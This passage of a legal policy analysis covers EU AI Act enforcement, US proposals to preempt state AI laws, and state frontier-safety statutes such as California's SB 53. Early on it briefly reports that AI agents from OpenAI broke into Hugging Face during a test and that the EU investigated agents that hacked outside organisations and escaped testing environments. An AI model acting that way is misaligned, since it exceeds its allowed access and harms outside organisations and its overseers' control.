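Developers of general-purpose models have owed these duties since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Skipping a $15 million test would therefore not be worth the risk if the Commission is likely to notice.

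The EU may not always notice incidents. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

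The AI Office started quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers before the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office now expected developers to have their documents ready, and either to have signed the code or to comply in some other way. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

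By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 also requires developers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development, and the two provisions are hard to reconcile. If the exemption applies, the developers would have no obligations under the act for these incidents, and the question of whether a precaution was proportionate would not arise. Disabled workers in the United States often lost their cases on a similar question, whether the law covered them, rather than on hardship.

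Legislators have meanwhile loosened parts of the act without changing its burden tests. A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Providers whose systems were already on the market also got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The amendments also added bans, from that same date, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown.

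The postponement gave every company 16 more months before the duty for high-risk systems applied, which is more relief than any single developer could hope to win by arguing that the duty was disproportionate. National governments were also late. The deadline for telling the Commission which authority would be the contact point for supervision was August 2025, but only eight of the EU's 27 member states had done so by March 2026.

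### How a developer's plea would fare

A developer that refused to run a test could plead disproportion in several ways, and its chances would depend heavily on which it chose.

A developer would almost certainly lose if it argued that Article 55 itself was disproportionate. Legislators had at least as much reason to worry about frontier models in 2024 as the Council had about hormones in 1988, and experts' disagreement about the danger would help the EU, as it did in *Fedesa*. The ruling against Amazon is an even closer precedent, because it also concerned expensive duties to assess risks to society. The chance that EU judges strike down the duty to evaluate models as disproportionate is probably below 5 percent.

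The developer would have a better chance arguing that the duty does not require this particular test. It might show that its model was too weak to justify ten weeks of testing, or that three weeks would reveal the same dangers. These arguments concern risk and effectiveness, so the price of the test would matter much less. A developer that had not signed the code would have to show that its own approach was adequate, so missing evidence would tend to hurt it. Signing would still leave some questions open, because the code leaves many choices to the developer and no EU court has ruled on what "proportionate to the risks" requires.

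A proportionality plea would be strongest against a severe order, such as one to withdraw a model from the EU market. The judges would be reviewing the Commission's decision about one company rather than a choice by elected legislators. They would ask whether a milder measure, such as an extra safeguard or a limit on who can use the model, would have been enough. They would leave the Commission some room on technical questions, but they normally check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion. The Commission could lose if it had not considered any milder measure, as EPA did over asbestos. Even then, the court would annul only the order, and the developer would still have to comply with the underlying duty.

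Judges have the most freedom over fines. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the act, so a developer that broke the rules might persuade them to lower the amount, but would still have to run the test next time.

Delay would also help developers less than it does in the United States. Challenging a Commission decision does not suspend it. A judge will suspend it before the final ruling only if the company shows, among other things, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges do not usually count financial loss as irreparable. A developer might argue that a frontier model is obsolete within months and that winning the case later could not bring back lost customers. If judges accepted that argument, they could suspend orders for most of a model's useful life, and the Commission would have much less power over frontier models than the text of the act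 suggests.

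## The federal proposals to displace state AI laws that impose an "undue burden"

In the EU's AI Act, words such as "proportionate" mostly affect how much a developer has to do, but US politicians have wanted to use "undue burden" to decide which state AI laws can exist. They came closest in June 2025, when two Republican senators agreed on a clause containing the phrase and abandoned it within two days. The White House revived the phrase in March 2026, but the leading House proposals since then omit it.

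### How the moratorium arose

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year pause on state and local AI rules as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz tied the pause to federal money. He first wanted to bar states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund, and later only from a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025). News From The States reports that the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, allowed a narrower version on 27 June.

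The Senate version was therefore a condition on a grant, not preemption in the strict sense, because a state could refuse the money and keep its laws. Opponents disagreed about how free that choice would be. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the Commerce Secretary could force states to accept by refusing to approve their broadband plans. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) also worried about the older broadband money, but expected many states to turn down a share of $500 million. That would leave in place the patchwork of state laws the sponsors complained about.

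Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to imitate artists' voices. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 27 June that she would try to remove the pause from the bill. Two days later she and Cruz announced a compromise that would shorten the pause to five years and exempt several kinds of state law. Blackburn told Axios (2025) that she was pleased Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

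### The clause, phrase by phrase

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* reproduces the exemption. The exemption covered a "generally applicable law or regulation", such as laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also covered common law, the judge-made rules behind lawsuits for negligence or fraud. To qualify, a law had to be one that "may address without undue or disproportionate burden" any AI model, AI system or automated decision system. It also had to do this "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose" behind it.

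A fraud law is "generally applicable" because it covers fraud committed by chatbot or by telephone. The listed examples are harder to classify, since states wrote many of their laws on online safety and cloned voices because of algorithms. A judge could have treated every listed category as generally applicable because Congress had listed it, or could have protected a child safety law only if it did not single out AI. Under the second reading, many child safety laws would have lost the exemption before anyone considered their burden. Cantwell thought the phrase would also endanger much older laws. Arkansas, for example, has restricted telemarketing with automatic diallers and recorded messages since 1981, and such laws treat machines differently from human callers.

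Because the wording was "undue or disproportionate", a law would lose its exemption if it imposed either kind of burden. "Undue" suggests an excessive burden. In European law, a burden is "disproportionate" if it is too large for the law's aim, but people also use the word for a burden that falls mostly on one group. In that second sense, a law that burdens AI companies only slightly could still lose its exemption, because it burdens nobody else.

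The last phrase ties the burden to the law's purpose. "Reasonably" suggests that the state need not choose the least burdensome measure, whereas EPA had to under the old chemicals act. A judge could also have used the phrase to decide what was undue, and accepted any burden the law reasonably needed to work. But "broader underlying purpose" seems to imply that the law has an aim wider than AI. The ELVIS Act's aim could be described as protecting performers from anyone who steals their voices or as stopping AI clones, and the first description would have helped Tennessee considerably more.

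Of the five questions that a court has to answer about any burden test, the clause fully answered none:

| Question | Answer in the text | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Whose burden counts? | The burden relates to AI models and systems | Whether to consider one company, the smallest company or the whole industry |
| Compared with what? | Perhaps the purpose of the law | Whether to compare cost with benefit, or AI with other technologies |
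| How large must it be? | None | Anything from slightly more than trivial to ruinous |
| Who must prove it? | None | The state or the challenger |
| Who decides? | None | How judges and the Commerce Department, which controlled the money, would share the decision |

Critics paid most attention to the burden of proof. Cantwell and the coalition both said that states would have to prove that a law imposed no undue burden, and Cantwell said that school districts, parents and consumers would have to as well. The clause contained no such rule, but their reading was reasonable because courts often make whoever claims an exemption prove that it applies. However, courts also usually expect a company to prove its claim that federal law displaces a state law. A state could not have known in advance which approach a judge would follow.

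### Whether the ELVIS Act would have survived

On the evening of the compromise, the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), which concluded that the clause would probably not protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. The ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, so AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects. That makes its burden disproportionate, and a law that imposed a disproportionate burden was not exempt, even if it belonged to a listed category.

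This works only if the burden condition applied to the whole list and not just to common law, the last item. Arnold and Bullock relied partly on a comma before the condition. That is weak support, and the copy of the clause in Cantwell's release doesn't have the comma. Their better argument was that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so a condition that applied only to common law would have had little effect.

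Their conclusion also assumes that "disproportionate" means falling mostly on AI. If a judge had instead compared the burden with the law's purpose, Tennessee would have had a decent chance of winning. A state defending a ban on child abuse images would have had a very good chance, since few costs are out of proportion to preventing such images. Arnold and Bullock acknowledged other readings were possible. They were more confident that companies would sue, because anyone facing enforcement of a state law could probably challenge it under the moratorium.

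The clause may have left state criminal laws on child abuse images in force. Cantwell's release implies, in its discussion of election deepfakes, that state laws with criminal penalties would have stayed enforceable. If that exception applied generally, prosecutors could still have charged people who made or shared child abuse images, and the clause would mainly have threatened civil lawsuits and duties on companies.

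Other critics made broader claims. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) argued that many laws against AI-driven harms burden AI disproportionately "by necessity". Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) said the clause undermined every state consumer protection law, which is an exaggeration, because a rule on food labels doesn't burden AI. Cantwell, more specifically, expected social media companies to use the clause against thousands of pending lawsuits, including one by families whose children died attempting challenges that spread on TikTok. These lawsuits concern recommendation algorithms, which companies could have called automated decision systems.

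The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, considered the compromise worse than the ten-year version in one important respect. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* quotes its complaint that even long-standing common law would now have to pass the burden test. Blackburn had accepted this new condition on all the exempted laws in exchange for having a few kinds mentioned by name. Arnold and Bullock also noted that the previous text had exempted generally applicable laws without this condition, and thought that facial recognition and data protection laws might lose their exemption.

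### The case for the compromise

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It said that the moratorium had never covered generally applicable laws, such as civil rights law, product recalls and common-law remedies, and that the new list only made this clearer. It wanted a pause because more than 1,000 AI-related laws were "popping up" across the country, and it feared that complying with them would hold back American firms competing with China. It called five years a "good start", during which Congress could work out a policy with the states.

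The R Street Institute did not think the burden language would undermine the exemption. It expected states to stretch the words "generally applicable" until they could regulate AI "without calling it such". That worry is plausible and a good reason to want some burden test, because without one a state could escape the pause by presenting an AI rule as consumer protection. But R Street did not explain what "undue or disproportionate burden" would mean if it did not narrow the exemption. Judges normally try to give each phrase in a statute some effect, so they would probably have found that this one narrowed the exemption at least a little.

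### The collapse of the deal

Blackburn abandoned the compromise almost at once. She told Axios (2025) that its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not object to preemption in principle, but wanted Congress to pass laws on children's online safety and privacy before it blocked state laws. Her office said she now supported removing the pause.

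Cantwell and another Democrat, Edward Markey, had filed an amendment to remove the pause. Even with every Democrat's support, they needed four Republican votes. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

The senators voted on the whole moratorium, so the margin is poor evidence of their views on the burden clause. But Axios reported that much of the objection to the deal concerned that language, and some of it came from the right. The conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis complained on Bannon's programme of a "semi-truck sized" loophole. Vague wording often helps legislators agree because each side can read it in its own way, but here both sides read it as a victory for technology companies.

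### One chatbot law under three readings

No court ever interpreted the clause, but older cases suggest how differently judges could have applied it. A New York proposal on Cantwell's list would have required chatbot companies to give suicide hotline information to users who mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Suppose a judge accepted this as a law on child online safety, and a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $400,000 to build a reliable detector and $100,000 a year to maintain it (these costs are invented).

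| Reading | What someone must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient to the state, as in *Pike* | The company must prove that the burden is clearly excessive compared with the benefit | New York keeps its law |
| Strict, as in *Hardison* | Somebody must show whether the cost is more than trifling | New York loses its law |
| Regulator must prove, as in the asbestos case | New York must prove that no lighter measure would protect users adequately | New York probably loses, unless it has good evidence |

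Under the first reading, the company would have to argue that half a million dollars in the first year was clearly too much to pay for a chance of preventing suicides. Under the second, the number of suicides prevented would not matter. Under the third, the company could propose a permanent link to the hotline at the bottom of the screen, which would cost almost nothing. New York would then need evidence that people in a crisis overlook such links, and it might not have any for a new kind of product.

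The *Hardison* reading was the least likely by 2025, because the Supreme Court had rejected it in *Groff* two years earlier. The word "reasonably" also made a court less likely to require New York to choose the least burdensome measure, though a judge could still have made the state prove its case. New York's proposal would therefore probably have survived a challenge that its burden was "undue". A challenge that the burden was "disproportionate" would have been more dangerous, because the proposal applied only to chatbots. If "disproportionate" meant falling mainly on AI, the proposal would have failed however little it cost.

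A state that took the money could not have enforced a duty to test frontier models for ten weeks, whatever the answers to these questions, because the duty singles out AI and belongs to none of the listed categories. For laws that did raise these questions, litigation could have lasted for much of the five-year moratorium. Minnesota's drug-pricing law, for example, was under an injunction for almost two years.

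### The White House framework

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws "that impose undue burdens" and create a "minimally burdensome national standard". The recommendation did not include bill text, but it would make some state laws easier to defend than under the 2025 clause. States would keep their generally applicable laws without those laws having to pass a burden test. The White House also specifically recommended that Congress let states enforce such laws against child sexual abuse material "even where such material is generated by AI".

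The framework also makes an undue burden the reason for displacing a state law, whereas the Blackburn–Cruz text required a law to avoid an undue burden to qualify for an exemption. If Congress kept the framework's arrangement, a company would probably have to prove the burden, since the company would be claiming that federal law displaced the state's.

The framework also says states should not "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that "would be lawful if performed without AI". This gives judges a baseline that the 2025 clause lacked, which is how the law treats the same activity without AI. For example, if anyone may publish an unlabelled leaflet, a state that required labels on leaflets written with AI would be burdening a lawful activity, and a court would have to decide whether the burden was undue. Fraud committed with AI would remain illegal, because fraud is illegal without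 AI.

A state that wanted to impose safety duties on frontier developers could not rely on the undue-burden test. The framework separately recommends, with no exceptions, that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", on the grounds that development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. Under that rule, a state could not require ten weeks of testing, however little the tests cost. States also could not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. The undue-burden test would therefore apply mainly to laws about the use of AI, which are less likely to address catastrophic risks.

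The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to make rules for AI. Unless Congress assigned an existing agency to define "undue burdens", judges would decide what it means. Elsewhere in the framework, the White House sensibly advised Congress to avoid "ambiguous standards about permissible content" that could cause excessive litigation, but "undue burdens" is also an ambiguous standard.

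Congress could use the phrase "undue burden" without asking judges to apply it. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball puts it in the findings, where Congress explains its reasons for a law. There, Congress would declare that the patchwork of state and local rules, especially those aimed at developers, poses "undue burdens on interstate commerce". Because Congress would have made that judgement itself, a judge would only have to decide whether a state law fell within the category Congress had displaced.

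### "Specifically regulating" development

The next major proposal would also have displaced state AI laws, but it did not use the phrase "undue burden". On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked for comments on a 269-page draft law (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). For three years, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Because this test depended on what a law regulated rather than on the cost of compliance, even an inexpensive rule about training a model would have been displaced. An expensive rule about using a model could have stayed in force.

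The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it, fine-tuning it and evaluating whether it was safe enough to deploy. A state law requiring ten weeks of testing would clearly have regulated development.

Other laws were harder to classify. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that no existing federal preemption clause uses the phrase "specifically regulating". The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would reach any state law with a connection to AI, but probably broader than "expressly regulates", which appears in the federal law on junk email. Under "expressly regulates", a court looks only at whether the state law names the forbidden subject. Bullock expected courts to look at how a law worked in practice.

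He based this on cases about similar clauses, including one about a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court held that the ban amounted to a command to slaughterhouses, so a federal law that barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate displaced it. California later successfully defended another pork sales rule, Proposition 12, but that challenge rested only on the dormant commerce clause. A state AI law written as a rule about sales or deployment may therefore survive a constitutional challenge and still be displaced by an express federal clause.

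Bullock thought that several laws would almost certainly be displaced, including a Texas ban on developing AI with intent to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many states' chatbot laws were at some risk because companies may be able to comply only by changing how they train their models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, gave a shorter list, naming California's training-data disclosure law and part of its watermarking law. It said that generally applicable laws on child abuse images would remain and that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A judge would start from the statute's text, so a sponsor's list would offer states only limited protection.

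Dropping the burden test made the draft more predictable but took away a state's best argument for a testing duty. Under an undue-burden clause, the state could at least argue that $15 million was a reasonable expense for a company with billions in revenue. In return, the draft offered federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and independent audits, whereas the 2025 moratorium offered almost nothing. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would also block stronger laws that states might pass over the next three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

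### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). States would keep generally applicable laws, most rules on the use of AI, laws protecting minors and rules for their own purchases. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed some of the changes but called the preemption controversial and criticised the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

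The bill has no burden test for state laws, but its use of "new" is ambiguous. The word could mean obligations that states create after the act passes, or any obligations beyond the federal ones. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, which already exist, so the sponsors evidently meant the second. A state defending its existing law would argue for the first.

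The three areas cover what a developer discloses, what outsiders check and which incidents it reports. They do not obviously cover a developer's duty to run its own tests, so a state might still be able to require ten weeks of testing, as long as it did not make the developer publish the results, hire an auditor or obtain approval before release. Such a duty would be hard to enforce, and developers would probably argue that it conflicted with the federal scheme anyway.

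The bill mostly limits its federal duties with numerical thresholds, whereas disability law uses an "undue hardship" test. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire a licensed organisation to assess whether it reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and cannot avoid this duty by arguing that it is too expensive.

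The bill defines risk reduction as "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its remaining catastrophic risk. This proportionality test is quite different from the British one, which compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes. Suppose a model could greatly speed up medical research and a $15 million test would remove a small but real danger. The developer would probably have to run the test under the British approach, but under the bill's definition it could argue that the model's benefits already outweighed the danger. Minimum federal standards could close this loophole, but the definition itself allows more risk for more useful models.

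The bill is much firmer about emergencies. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" even if a correction could remove the danger, though the order would have to describe any such correction. EPA, by contrast, lost its asbestos ban partly because it had not ruled out lighter measures. The Secretary would still need adequate evidence, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

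### After the midterm elections

The administration tried to displace state laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 targeted "onerous" state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement about Colorado's AI Act. The commission suggested that federal law implicitly displaced laws like Colorado's where they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May.

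Democrats will control the House of Representatives from January 2027 as a result of the November 2026 midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This would reverse the effect of the earlier proposals on strong state laws. Three other House members released their own outline the same day (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A Senate draft from September relies on a duty of care.

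A federal floor would make a developer's costs irrelevant to preemption, but judges would need a way to tell which law was more protective. For example, a state might require the developer to run ten weeks of tests, while the federal law required an outside audit of no fixed length. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by letting states add duties to the federal ones, so that the developer had to complete both the tests and the audit. President Trump would have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto, and his administration has spent the past year trying to remove state AI laws. A compromise that protects some stronger state laws and displaces others therefore seems more likely before 2029 than a pure floor.

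## State AI laws under the commerce clause

Until Congress displaces state AI laws, companies that object to them have to rely mainly on the Constitution. Elon Musk's xAI has sued over AI laws in three states since December 2025, and the federal government joined one of the suits. In that suit, xAI also claimed that the law burdened interstate commerce, but the state replaced the law before any judge ruled on the claim. No court seems to have decided whether an AI law violates the dormant commerce clause. No one appears to have challenged the three state laws that deal most directly with catastrophic risk, those of California, New York and Illinois.

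### Three laws on one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *SB 53* in September 2025. It covers any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they identify dangerous abilities in their models, reduce the risks, use outside assessors, protect their models from theft and manage the risks of using them internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

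All frontier developers, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger. The law targets catastrophes, meaning single incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe any tests, set a minimum level of safety or make developers wait for approval. A large developer would have to run a ten-week, $15 million test only if its own framework promised one. Even then, the maximum penalty for skipping it would be $1 million per violation, a fifteenth of the test's cost. The developer could also amend its framework to drop the test, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

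New York and Illinois have since adopted much the same law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their laws and California's as using one core template. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was originally harsher, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these by 90% and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and made the required disclosures.

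| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Large developers file a statement and share the state's costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

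None of these laws excuses a developer because compliance costs too much. California and New York mention proportionality only in their findings, which express the hope that developers will take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". They protect small companies with the revenue threshold instead of an undue-burden defence, so courts do not have to decide what a particular company can afford.

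### The executive order

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. As Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains, the order did not displace any state law, because a president generally cannot do that without Congress. It told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department was to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, on the grounds that their laws violated the commerce clause, conflicted with federal regulations or were otherwise unlawful.
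- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- Agencies were to look for grants they could withhold from states whose laws were on that list. These included the part of the $42 billion broadband fund that states had not planned to spend on building networks, which came to more than $21 billion.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones.

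The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that no other agency met the order's March deadline, and the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list by late April.

The order uses "onerous" differently from the way a statute uses "undue burden." The Commerce Department decides which laws are onerous, and listing a law does not invalidate it, but the state could be sued or lose broadband funds. Bullock expects the loss of funds to matter most, particularly in smaller conservative states that need the money, whereas California and New York can afford to lose it. If Bullock is right, the order will do little to the three frontier laws but may discourage other states from copying them. That effect would be hard to measure because it would mean counting laws that states decided not to pass.

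The administration may have come close to targeting SB 53. A leaked draft of the order criticised the law by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation, but the final version named only Colorado's law. Bullock then lowered his estimate of the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". A year later, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over it.

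### The xAI lawsuits

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 applied to systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Their developers and the businesses using them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the company claimed that the act regulated businesses outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce. It also claimed that the act violated free speech and equal protection and was too vague.

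The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, but only to argue equal protection. Its complaint did not mention interstate effects, even though the executive order had listed the commerce clause first among the grounds for suing states. The department's lawyers may have thought the commerce claim was weak, or they may have preferred to present the case as a fight against "woke ideology", as the department did in public.

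xAI agreed not to ask for a preliminary injunction until Colorado had written its detailed rules, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the judge had decided on the injunction. In May, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the replacement, while it was still awaiting the governor's signature, as relying more on disclosure. The original act had been due to take effect on 30 June, so companies never had to comply with it.

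xAI therefore got most of what it wanted without winning any ruling. It would be wrong to give the commerce claim much credit for this. Colorado had already postponed the act, and Weiser and the governor had both said publicly that a patchwork of state rules "poses significant challenges" for the technology sector. A company arguing undue burden could hardly have hoped for a more useful statement from the official defending the law.

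xAI's earlier suit, *xAI v. Bonta*, concerns a California law known as AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. A federal judge refused to block the law. California then told the appeals court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

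In July 2026 xAI sued over a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. Each violation can cost a company $500,000. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists free speech as the only ground for the suit. The judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law to sue. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests strongly favoured the state. xAI appealed the same day.

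SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, so a developer that asked for a preliminary injunction now would have waited much longer than xAI did in Minnesota. California would certainly point to that delay. The developer could still sue and win a permanent injunction after a trial, but it would have to comply with the law until then.

The burden of proof helps explain why xAI has relied more on free speech than on the commerce clause. Under *Pike*, the challenger has to prove that the burden on commerce is clearly excessive, while in many free speech cases the state has to justify its law. Disclosure laws are especially open to free speech challenges because they compel companies to speak. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on AB 2013 could therefore matter more to SB 53 than any commerce clause case now in the courts. SB 53 may even be somewhat easier to challenge on free speech grounds than AB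 2013, since assessing catastrophic risk involves more opinion than listing datasets.

### What SB 53 costs

A developer that challenged SB 53 under the commerce clause would struggle to show that California was protecting its own firms from outsiders. The law treats companies from every state alike, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. The developer would therefore need *Pike* balancing, and would first have to show that the law burdens interstate commerce.

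The paperwork costs a large company little. Bullock calls SB 53 a "light-touch" law because it requires the kind of safety protocol that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. The California Legislature found something similar about the major developers. A company can also meet the duty to report on a new model with its "system card", the document on abilities and test results that developers usually publish when they release a model. If compliance cost $2 million a year, an invented figure that is probably too high, it would take 0.4 percent of revenue from the smallest company with the full set of duties. Even Iowa's truck ban, which cost the industry millions of dollars a year, was not struck down because of cost alone.

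Testing and security are expensive, but SB 53 lets the developer decide how much of either to promise. A company that called this burden excessive would be objecting to commitments it chose itself. It could reply that the law makes weakening a promise embarrassing, because the company must publish its reason. That is a real constraint, but it would be odd for a judge to treat it as a burden on interstate commerce.

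In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, supports the challengers by arguing that state AI bills like those in California and New York impose complex procedures on small developers with no ties to the state, who cannot easily pass on the cost. This is a fair objection to laws that cover every developer, but it has little force against SB 53 because few start-ups use 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A start-up that did, but had less than $500 million in revenue, would only have to publish a short report on each model, report incidents, be honest about its risks and give whistleblowers some protection.

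### Whether a developer can treat one state differently

A state law burdens interstate commerce more heavily if a company has to change what it does everywhere to comply. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law on adult material online because website owners could not tell which readers were in New York. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that the executive order relies on this outdated picture of the internet. Companies can now locate their users, and they already adjust their products to different countries' laws. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh made a similar argument about geolocation in 2023. If a service can apply a state's rule only to people in that state, it is much harder to claim that the state is regulating the whole country.

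The essay also relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. The Court acknowledged that the internet had changed greatly since its decisions in the 1990s. But *Paxton* was a free speech case, so it supports the commerce clause argument only indirectly.

The argument mostly works for a chatbot. The model runs on the company's servers, which can estimate a user's location from their internet address. xAI could refuse certain requests from Minnesota without changing its image model. Some users would hide their location, so a state law would be more likely to survive a challenge if it required reasonable efforts instead of perfect results.

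Geolocation doesn't help with a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't control where people run it. a16z is right that open-source developers have the fewest ways to keep a product out of one state. If Minnesota's ban applied to downloadable models, a developer might have to remove the banned capability for everyone or stop publishing the model.

A developer can comply with SB 53 without geolocating its users. It has to publish its framework for California, but it does not have to give anyone a different model, and people in Texas can ignore the document. The developer therefore could not use a lack of geolocation as an argument against the law.

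### Conflict among the states

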